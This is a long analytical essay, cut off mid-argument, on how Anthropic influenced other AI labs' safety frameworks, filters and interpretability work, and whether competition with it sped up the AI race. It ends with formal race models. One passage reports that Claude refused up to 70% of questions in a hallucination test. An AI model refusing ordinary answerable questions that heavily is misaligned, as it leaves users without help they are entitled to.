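- accountability to outsiders

Anthropic was the first company to adopt the idea, but the idea came from outside the company. Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

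In a footnote, Google DeepMind credited the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI for the approach, which it called by the British government's phrase, "Responsible Capability Scaling". In its acknowledgements, it thanked only METR among outside organisations.

ARC Evals had personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, whom ARC Evals thanked for help with the framing, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Christiano was one of the first members of the trust that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. A small group of people, many of them formerly at OpenAI, worked out the idea together and then applied it at different organizations, so it is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves as a company.

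### Would it have happened without Anthropic?

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic played only a minor part. In May 2023, four months before the RSP, DeepMind researchers and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center published a paper arguing that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to make decisions about training and release. In July the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to promise safety testing. Anthropic later admitted that it had already promised the White House most of its ASL-2 release measures.

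Before the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, British ministers asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine things such a policy might cover, with responsible capability scaling first. On 26 October OpenAI produced a paper for the summit that described its Preparedness Framework, then in development, according to the summary *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI was therefore working on its framework within six weeks of Anthropic's publication, and possibly earlier.

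The later dates follow the diplomatic calendar even more closely. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to common commitments. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government said that companies without a framework would publish one before the following summit, in France in early 2025.

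Of the sixteen companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other nine frameworks appeared after Seoul. On this account, companies wrote them under pressure from governments, using METR's template. Britain would still have held its summit if Anthropic had never existed, and OpenAI and DeepMind would still have had to present something there.

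This account is plausible, and it is probably right about the nine. Anthropic's policy was public for eight months before Seoul, and in that time only OpenAI and DeepMind produced their own. Anthropic's example had a modest effect until governments set a deadline. Even with the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, including two breakaway labs, Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China.

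Government pressure explains the first few months less well, because governments needed something definite to ask for. When Britain published its list in late October 2023, Anthropic had already given an example of a company's scaling policy, and the Seoul text is recognisably a general version of the same scheme. If British officials took the scheme partly from Anthropic, their pressure helped spread Anthropic's example. But Anthropic also drew on governments' ideas, writing that its policy reflected emerging proposals from the British, European and American governments.

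OpenAI's internal drafts might show how much influence Anthropic had. If OpenAI's staff were writing a framework with thresholds before September 2023, Anthropic probably affected little more than its release date. If they started in the weeks after the RSP came out, Anthropic's influence was larger. Until someone publishes those drafts, a reasonable guess is that Anthropic brought the first frameworks forward by some months and made them more specific, and that most companies on the list would eventually have written some kind of document anyway.

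### Did the idea need a competing lab to carry it?

If METR, a small non-profit, could design the framework and persuade companies to use it, people who left OpenAI over safety might have achieved the same thing without building a competitor.

An evaluator can advise several companies at once, because it isn't trying to take their customers, and can compare their policies in public without an obvious motive to run down a rival. METR keeps an index of published policies, and METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts and free conversation to any frontier lab that wants to write one. SaferAI went further and helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues, who disclose this, later ranked G42 third of twelve, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. G42's ranking is therefore less independent than the others, but it suggests that outside experts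 can directly improve a company's paperwork.

An evaluator has no frontier model to hold back, so it can recommend a pause but can't make one, and it can't learn from experience whether a safeguard drives customers away. It also depends on the labs for access to their models before release. METR's staff seem to have understood this. In 2023 they wrote that they hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, then test it in practice and work out the logistics. They expected governments to benefit later from that experience and from being able to hire the people who had it. Stelling and colleagues give a similar reason for comparing companies, which is that once one company commits to a measure, it is harder for the others to call it impractical.

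Anthropic was the first company to adopt this kind of safety policy, within about two and a half years of opening. The first adopter had to have a frontier model, so an evaluator could not have taken Anthropic's place, but it did not have to be a breakaway lab. OpenAI or DeepMind could have gone first, and DeepMind's researchers had published much of the reasoning before Anthropic had a policy. Anthropic, however, was willing to be bound, at least on paper, before anyone compelled it.

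Having a real policy also made the debate more confusing. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He complained that there was just one actual policy, Anthropic's, while people at ARC Evals defended "some platonic ideal of an RSP", and that people kept conflating the two. Praise for the ideal could then make a company with a looser policy look better. Other readers feared that voluntary policies would become an excuse not to regulate. ARC Evals edited its page a month after publication to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

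### From company policy to law

Three sets of rules now oblige or encourage companies to have a framework. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish one that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

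Williams and Freund call the companies' frameworks a foundation for all three. The resemblance is plain, and in this case Anthropic isn't the only one to acknowledge it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state bills with European rules and company policies up to June 2026. Its researchers found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

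California's interest in responsible scaling also dates back to at least 2023. That year ARC Evals cited a speech by Britain's technology secretary, a blog post by Anthropic and a press release from a California state senator as places where people were already discussing the idea. The senator was very probably Scott Wiener, who went on to write both SB 1047 and SB 53. So the idea reached legislators at about the same time as companies, and SB 53 might have looked much the same if OpenAI had never published anything. Anthropic also helped by endorsing SB 53 shortly before it passed, which made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier lab could accept it.

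Legal requirements have probably done more than Anthropic's example to keep companies improving their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

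The California fine may even discourage companies from making precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what legally counts as violating a framework. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" has much less to fear from a prosecutor than one that writes "we will pause", so lawyers have more reason to prefer the vaguer wording than they would have had when the framework was only a promise.

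### Filters for biological weapons

Anthropic says some other companies now have classifiers similar to those it switched on in May 2025, but it doesn't name the companies or claim that they copied it.

The dates don't support the idea that other companies simply copied Anthropic's filters. Filters are older than Anthropic's frameworks. OpenAI offered developers a tool for detecting harmful text in 2022, and Anthropic was already running a classifier on Claude's conversations when it wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy. For biology, Anthropic's researchers published a method for building robust classifiers early in 2025. That April, OpenAI announced a monitor that blocked biological and chemical threats on its new o3 and o4-mini models, about five weeks before Anthropic turned on its own safeguards.

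A common cause explains this better than imitation does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were both getting better at biology, and both companies' frameworks tied this ability to stronger safeguards. If Anthropic had any influence here, it was mostly through its framework. OpenAI's framework has since become more detailed than Anthropic's about what misuse safeguards must achieve. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest mark on this point because it set separate goals for resisting users' tricks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to vetted people. No company stated a measurable target, such as the share of attacks that may succeed.

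### Constitutions and model specifications

In December 2022, Anthropic's researchers described "constitutional AI", a method that trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of written principles. In May 2023 the company published the principles it used for Claude. A year later, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority.

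OpenAI published its first Model Spec after Anthropic published its list of principles, so it may have imitated Anthropic, but little else suggests it did. OpenAI had already released part of its instructions to the people who rated its models' answers, in February 2023. The first Model Spec read more like a rulebook for those raters and for the public than like a list of principles for a model to apply to itself. Anthropic had itself borrowed some of the principles in its 2023 list from rules that DeepMind wrote for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both facing complaints that outsiders couldn't tell whether a strange answer was a fault or a policy, and publishing the intended behaviour is an obvious response.

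The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with leading the industry in publishing both its model specifications and its system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. This suggests that rivals hadn't fully matched Anthropic's practice by July 2026.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the practice where rivals most clearly took something from Anthropic, but it has the least direct effect on what they release. Amodei has said that other companies started interpretability teams partly because of Anthropic's. The practice didn't begin there, since Chris Olah, the co-founder who leads the work, had done it at Google and then at OpenAI. His departure moved a research programme from OpenAI to Anthropic, and OpenAI had to rebuild some of what it lost.

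Anthropic added a larger commitment and some influential results. In October 2023 its researchers showed that a tool called a sparse autoencoder could split the tangled activity inside a small language model into thousands of features, many of which a person could understand. By the following summer, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published work that applied the tool to larger models and cited Anthropic's research. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, had worked with Olah at Anthropic.

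This is the only practice for which the dates, the citations and the method all point to Anthropic's influence. But another group of researchers published much the same technique a few weeks before Anthropic, so other companies may have taken it from them. Scientists borrow from one another all the time and don't need a race to the top to do it. A research team also costs far less than a training run, and it can publish excellent papers without delaying a launch.

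### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but got more answers wrong.

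Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI adopted the practice of testing a competitor's models from the other. Outside evaluators, including METR and the British government's AI institute, had been testing both companies' models for some time. A competing lab could add private tests and staff who knew where to look, and the results were embarrassing enough to both companies to be believable. The companies published them despite a commercial dispute a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. However, this was a single exercise between two companies, and because the models were already on sale, it couldn't have stopped a dangerous release.

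### What the copied documents show about culture

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mainly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores are a rough guide to which parts of Anthropic's policy other companies adopted. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately high, and a company that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would score only 54%.

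Companies readily copied the procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing one. They were much less willing to give anyone the job of objecting. Anthropic's first policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions about training and release. Eight of the other companies scored zero for having such an executive, and none scored more than 25%. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Only G42 had a formal management committee for risk, and no company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

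Rivals left out the part of Anthropic's policy that would have constrained their managers most, which is roughly what a sceptic about safety culture would predict. A release procedure makes a company look organised and places little burden on it, while a senior officer with the power to refuse can block a launch. Even having such an officer is limited evidence of a safety culture, since Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's officer is there to challenge decisions or to share in making them.

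The scores are less useful for measuring culture itself. On the criterion for risk culture, xAI and Anthropic both got 50%. xAI earned its mark partly by saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic partly by promising regular training in information security. Equal scores don't show that the two companies treat risk alike. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They graded what companies had written, so a careful company with thin documentation might score below a careless one with well-written policies. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

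Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems, is a less clear-cut example. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises fresh safety tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When Model Republic asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. That may be a fair reading of the rule or a convenient one. Google's own staff made the decision, and no independent body could overrule them before the release.

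## Did competition from Anthropic make other labs move faster?

Other companies borrowed from Anthropic's safety policies while also reacting to its products. According to Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023), every split among the founders of the big AI labs created more competition, which pushed the companies to develop AI even faster.

People who say Anthropic made other labs move faster often conflate three claims. The first is that Anthropic advanced capabilities by building models that could do things no earlier model could. The second is that it worried rivals into releasing products sooner than they had planned. The third is that it shortened the overall timeline, so that very powerful AI will arrive earlier than it would have without the company. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a rival that rushes out a product based on an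 old model has released something sooner without adding to what AI can do.

There is strong evidence that Anthropic advanced capabilities, and fairly good evidence that it hastened one very important release, ChatGPT. The evidence that it shortened the overall timeline is much weaker.

### Claude and ChatGPT, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the company published in March 2023, says Anthropic wanted to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and had started to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also acknowledges a dilemma for safety labs, which have to build large models because some safety methods only work on them, but must also try hard not to speed up the release of dangerous technology.

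OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman immediately told his staff to hurry out a competing one. A fuller version of the article in Inside Retail dates the rumours about Anthropic's chatbot to mid-November. One source recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

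All four sources are anonymous, and Reuters published their account three and a half years after the events, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the account fits a much earlier New York Times article, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), which reported that OpenAI's workers got an unexpected assignment in mid-November to release a chatbot fast. Willison, a software developer who summarised the article on his blog, took from it that OpenAI had mainly wanted to stop other companies from upstaging it. That version is about rivals in general. The claim that the rival was Anthropic comes from Reuters and from the journalist Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI also says that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot hurried the launch. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, but Reuters's sources agree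 with her on this point.

The rumour probably hurried OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so if it would otherwise have released its assistant that day, the public got a chatbot about three and a half months early. ChatGPT was a new product, but OpenAI customers were already widely using the model behind it, GPT-3.5.

The product still changed what other companies did. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* reports that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, Google declared a "code red" and rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard, Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and China's technology giants rushed to build chatbots too. An assistant launched with GPT-4 in March would presumably have had much the same effect, since it would have been a better product. If so, Anthropic's rumoured chatbot made the boom start one season earlier.

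Anthropic could also claim some credit for holding Claude back. A launch in the summer of 2022 might have started the boom then, so waiting may have delayed the race by about half a year. The delay ended when word of the chatbot got out and OpenAI reacted much as it might have reacted to a launch. A lab that keeps a model private to avoid a race also has to keep it secret, which is hard when its founders used to work with its main competitor's staff.

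### Was the delay a signal?

In October 2023 Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper on AI for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. It was about costly signals, statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. Words are cheap, so a rival has more reason to believe a promise that would be expensive to break. Toner and her co-authors described four ways to make a signal costly:

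- tying hands, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, such as building testing facilities
- instalment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may earn back later

They gave Anthropic's delay as an example of instalment costs. By waiting until another company had released a similar product, they wrote, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They were more critical of OpenAI. It had published a long and well-received account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

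Altman was reportedly angry enough about the paper to try to remove Toner from the board, and that November she was one of the directors who fired him.

Delaying its chatbot set Anthropic back, and Reuters estimates that it needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI. But the delay could reassure only rivals who knew about it, and Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until March 2023, after ChatGPT was out. In November 2022 OpenAI had heard a rumour about the chatbot and had little reason to think that Anthropic meant to hold it back. The delay also signalled only that Anthropic wouldn't start a race, since a company that waits for others to go first will still join as soon as a competitor starts one.

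### The promise that may not have been a promise

Several people outside Anthropic believed it had made a broader commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, reportedly thought the same.

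The pseudonymous writer Gwern described the supposed policy in more detail, after a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Anthropic would spend heavily on computing power and build models at or beyond the frontier so that it could study them. To stay relevant without speeding up the race, it would sell only its second-best work, wait for someone else to release something better, and then catch up. Gwern thought that the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy, because Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

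In April 2023 TechCrunch, a technology news site, published parts of a pitch that Anthropic had made to investors. Anthropic described a model that would need about 10^25 calculations to train, and predicted that the companies with the best models in the middle of the decade would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics asked how Anthropic could tell some backers that it would avoid a meaningful lead and tell others that the leaders would soon be impossible to catch.

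Gwern saw no contradiction, because a lab can be far ahead without releasing its best model. If the two leading companies each hold back improvements, a newcomer that spends $10 billion to catch up will face a price cut or a better release and lose its money, as challengers to Intel and AMD did in computer chips. Others thought this was a strained reading of a pitch to investors. They argued that "anyone" would naturally include OpenAI, and that few investors would knowingly fund a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that investors had already accepted odder terms from OpenAI, which had told them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

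The dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities became serious in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3. It announced that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that he had known many of its senior staff before he joined and had never heard any of them make such a promise. He had heard them say that they wanted to think carefully about releases, but always as "general thoughts about strategy". He thought the belief in a promise came from an honest misunderstanding that people had passed along. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong offered to bet against that. He said he had talked to more of the people involved, and that several Anthropic employees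 seemed to think an earlier commitment no longer bound them. Another participant reported that an Anthropic employee had called the idea of a promise widespread in 2022. Hubinger had seen what the employee wrote and thought it also described strategy rather than a promise.

Nobody has produced a written promise, and the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* post, which is critical of Anthropic, concedes that it was "not a hard public commitment". But Moskovitz, Gwern and Singh reported much the same thing, so it is unlikely that one listener invented it. The most plausible explanation is that Amodei described his intentions in a way that people took as a promise, and that Anthropic had little incentive to correct them while the impression helped it with investors and recruits. Critics find even this explanation damaging, because a company that accidentally misleads a major backer while raising money to build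 something it calls dangerous has at least been careless about something important. Anthropic could have ended the argument by stating its policy after Claude 3 came out, but it still hadn't done so when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months later.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that it had been naive to believe the commitment, because hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could hold back from advancing its field for long. Habryka said that he had also expected Anthropic to break the commitment. But he pointed out that its early supporters formed their view before ChatGPT, when it was easier to imagine an AI company free of commercial pressure.

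### Did Claude 3 advance the frontier, and did it hurry anyone?

Outsiders disagreed at first about how good Claude 3 was. Some noted that Opus did much better than GPT-4, which was already a year old, on only one test, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4 on others. Habryka became more convinced over the following weeks that Opus was a meaningful advance. The question matters much less now because Anthropic's later models have regularly set the standard. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of May 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that was so good at finding security holes in software that the company limited it to a select group of users until it had built safeguards against hackers. This was another case of holding back, though Anthropic cited misuse and did not mention racing. That same week it released a new model, Claude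 Opus 4.8, to everyone else, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as playing catch-up.

In *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative*, written the same month, AI safety researcher Logan Riggs considered whether Claude 3 would make rivals hurry. If OpenAI released its next model three months early in response, he argued, it would have to cut safety testing and trials with users, since it could hardly shorten the main training or later tuning and still beat Claude 3. Riggs didn't think this would matter much for the next model, but he worried that it could set a precedent for cutting tests on later, more dangerous ones.

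Riggs thought it unlikely that OpenAI would move faster because of Claude 3, since the new model wasn't far enough ahead to force a change of plan. He could imagine OpenAI spending less on safety research than it would have with a comfortable lead, but he also credited Anthropic with pushing OpenAI to do more of that research. A competitor might learn something about Anthropic's methods from a published model or its test results, which Riggs thought would speed up the overall timeline by at most three months. He made clear that this was a guess, and that only OpenAI's staff would know whether Claude 3 contained anything new to them.

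*Anthropic AI made the right call* goes further and argues that the release slowed things down. If OpenAI has the only excellent model, investors expect it to charge high prices for years and will give it a lot of money. If three companies have comparable models, investors don't know who will win, so each company gets perhaps a third as much. Competition also lowers everyone's expected profits.

This argument holds only if the total amount of money stayed roughly fixed, and it has not. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Three months later they put in $65 billion more at a valuation of $965 billion. Meanwhile OpenAI was raising $122 billion. OpenAI might have raised even more as a monopolist, but competition between two strong companies seems to have attracted money that a single company would have struggled to spend. The argument still partly holds for Google, a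 large investor in Anthropic, because some of the money and chips it gave Anthropic might otherwise have gone to its own models.

### Claude Code

OpenAI responded most visibly to Anthropic after late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers hand whole tasks to a model. According to Reuters, OpenAI, which earned much of its money from people paying for ChatGPT, then redoubled its efforts in business software and moved more resources into Codex, its own coding product. Its chief revenue officer argued in a message to staff that Anthropic's reported revenue was inflated, and two people told Reuters that such messages were meant to reassure employees demoralised by Anthropic's growth.

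Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules now seem to follow each other. In the first week of February 2026 both released new coding models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) called "dueling releases". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI following soon, and vice versa. In June OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares, a week after Anthropic did. Three people said that Altman had told his finance chief, who doubted the company could be ready so quickly, to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could.

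Close release dates are weak evidence that competition made a lab move faster. Two companies that release models every few months will sometimes do so in the same week, and a company can hold back a finished model for a few days to spoil a rival's announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it released GPT-5.3-Codex early or just chose a convenient day. OpenAI's shift of staff and money toward coding is better evidence, because it took those resources from other work.

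Google also alarmed OpenAI. In late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" because of Google's Gemini 3, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. He ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and paused work on advertising and shopping features. Anthropic has reacted to OpenAI, too. According to Reuters, Amodei moved his researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, around late 2024 after he saw OpenAI's early success with them.

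Which products companies compete on may matter as much as how hard they compete. Without Claude Code, OpenAI might have put more of its people to work on shopping assistants and advertising. Unlike those products, coding tools are used by AI companies in their own research, so if Anthropic pulled its rivals toward coding a year earlier than they would have gone, it may have sped up the whole field, including itself. This is probably the best argument that Anthropic shortened the timeline, although nobody has measured the effect.

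### The critics' case

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, goes further. He argues that Anthropic's founders had been speeding up AI for years before they left OpenAI, always with safety as the excuse.

Ellen starts in 2020, when four of Anthropic's future founders helped write a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size. Several of the same people then co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Over about three years, by Ellen's count, the group increased the training data a hundredfold and the computing power ten-thousandfold. They published their methods, which showed competitors what to try. He argues that no other company was ready to do the same. Even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, the head of AI research at Google, couldn't persuade the company's executives to invest much more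 in language models. Without these results, Microsoft might not have put $1 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI might have run short of computing power. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

Ellen says they then founded a competitor and did it again. Anthropic's engineers built models that write code on their own and operate a computer, which safety researchers ten years earlier would have listed among the things to avoid. He accepts that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but thinks this is a poor standard.

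Some in the founders' circle argued for scaling early. If researchers held back while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, somebody would eventually use all the accumulated hardware at once, and AI would improve too suddenly for society to adapt. Paul Christiano and, later, Altman both made this argument. Ellen replies that any company in a race could say the same, and that Altman went on to seek huge investments in new chip factories, which would add to the hardware he was supposed to be using up.

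The Anthropic employee who criticised Hao also rejected Ellen's essay, saying that many of its factual claims were wrong, though he didn't list them, and that it was too one-sided to deserve a detailed answer. A more basic problem is that the strongest part of the case concerns what the founders did as OpenAI employees. They may well have shortened the timeline by scaling GPT-3, but they did that before they left. If they had stayed, they would presumably have kept scaling models at OpenAI, with its money and Microsoft's computers. Critics of breakaway labs therefore need to compare two competing groups of researchers against the same people working together in one company.

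Ellen also believes that nobody will ever be able to control AI smarter than people, and therefore that no amount of safety research could make up for lost time. Someone who thinks the problem can be solved, and that solving it requires working with the best models, will judge the same history differently.

### Would someone else have done it?

Anthropic's defenders usually reply that the technology was coming anyway. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested early in Anthropic, makes this argument for investors. He says his critics wrongly assume that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that if he and his friends had said no, ordinary venture capital would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as it did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. The founders might even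 have got a better price. By his account, they took money from people worried about AI to limit the influence of investors' desire for profit on their early strategy.

Tallinn concedes part of the criticism. His approach is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, and he admits that this looks worse under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Even if one investor's refusal would have changed nothing, a refusal by all the investors who worry about AI might have. He also accepts that investing signalled approval, which made him hesitate at the time, and that recognisably sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. But when he imagines a world in which he had declined, he doesn't "see it being obviously better". Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down the chance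 to invest, mainly because he didn't want to endorse Anthropic's plans and feared that owning a share would bias him. He rejects the argument from decision theory because he doubts that people's choices are linked in that way.

Tallinn's reply is more convincing about his investment than about the founders. Other investors could have replaced him, but few people in 2020 had just built the largest language model in the world, so it is much harder to argue that another dozen researchers would have founded an equally strong company that year.

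The claim that Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would have raced without Anthropic is much more convincing for the years after ChatGPT's release than for the years before it. Ellen is right that Google's executives were slow to move before November 2022. After that, they had plenty of reason to hurry whether or not Anthropic existed. OpenAI already had a chat assistant in development and a possible launch date, so the boom would most likely have begun by the spring of 2023 even without Anthropic.

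The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic might have ended in November 2023. After firing Altman, OpenAI's directors spoke to Amodei about merging the labs under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive later testified that they considered the idea "extremely briefly". A merged lab would still have competed with Google and other labs.

The speed-up that anyone can tie to a particular act by Anthropic is about three and a half months for ChatGPT, if the Reuters account is right, and at most three months for Claude 3, by Riggs's guess. Those figures leave out the steady pressure of a strong competitor over five years, which could add up to much more. They also leave out the months OpenAI might have gained if it had kept Amodei's team. Some defenders would accept an even larger speed-up to keep people worried about AI risk at the frontier, because they think a boycott by all such people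 would slow progress only slightly.

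## What do models of an AI race say about adding one more lab?

Nobody can observe how the years since 2020 would have gone without Anthropic, but researchers have modeled simplified races and worked out what happens when one more competitor joins. These models leave out almost everything about real companies. They are useful mainly because building one requires stating exactly why another competitor would raise the danger, and when it would not.

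### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (journal version 2016), models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity towards one another, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

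Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, each of the n teams sets its safety at µ/(en), or at 1 if µ/(en) is above 1. Safety falls as teams are added, because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by taking a risk. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 1/2 with two teams and 2/3 with three.

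If each team knows its own capability but not the others', adding a team can lower the chance of disaster. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, where cutting corners gains a team very little compared with skill, going from two teams to three lowers the chance from 2.1% to 0.9%. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With µ at 1, though, adding the third team raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 63%.

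Lower enmity always reduced the risk. Founders who leave a lab after a quarrel and start their own may increase enmity as well as the number of labs.

### Why each lab races harder when there are more of them

In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presented a numerical model of a race between AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to devote to making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

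A lab that slows down gives safety research more time to catch up before its models become very dangerous, but it also spends more months running models that are already somewhat dangerous. In Gan's main scenario the extra safety research matters more, so delay reduces the risk. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month, V, and measures it in cumulative hazard, H, a running total of danger that gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If the probability is 75% and V is 8.3% a month, one more month of delay by every lab would lower the probability to about 73%.

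A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of every lab. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning by an amount that depends on the contest sensitivity, κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Now suppose that N identical labs are all moving at the same speed, and one of them considers arriving a month sooner. It has to weigh a cost against two gains:

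- The industry's hazard rises by V/N, because each lab's models account for one Nth of the danger.
- The lab gets its money a month earlier, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. Gan sets r at 0.25%, or 3% a year.
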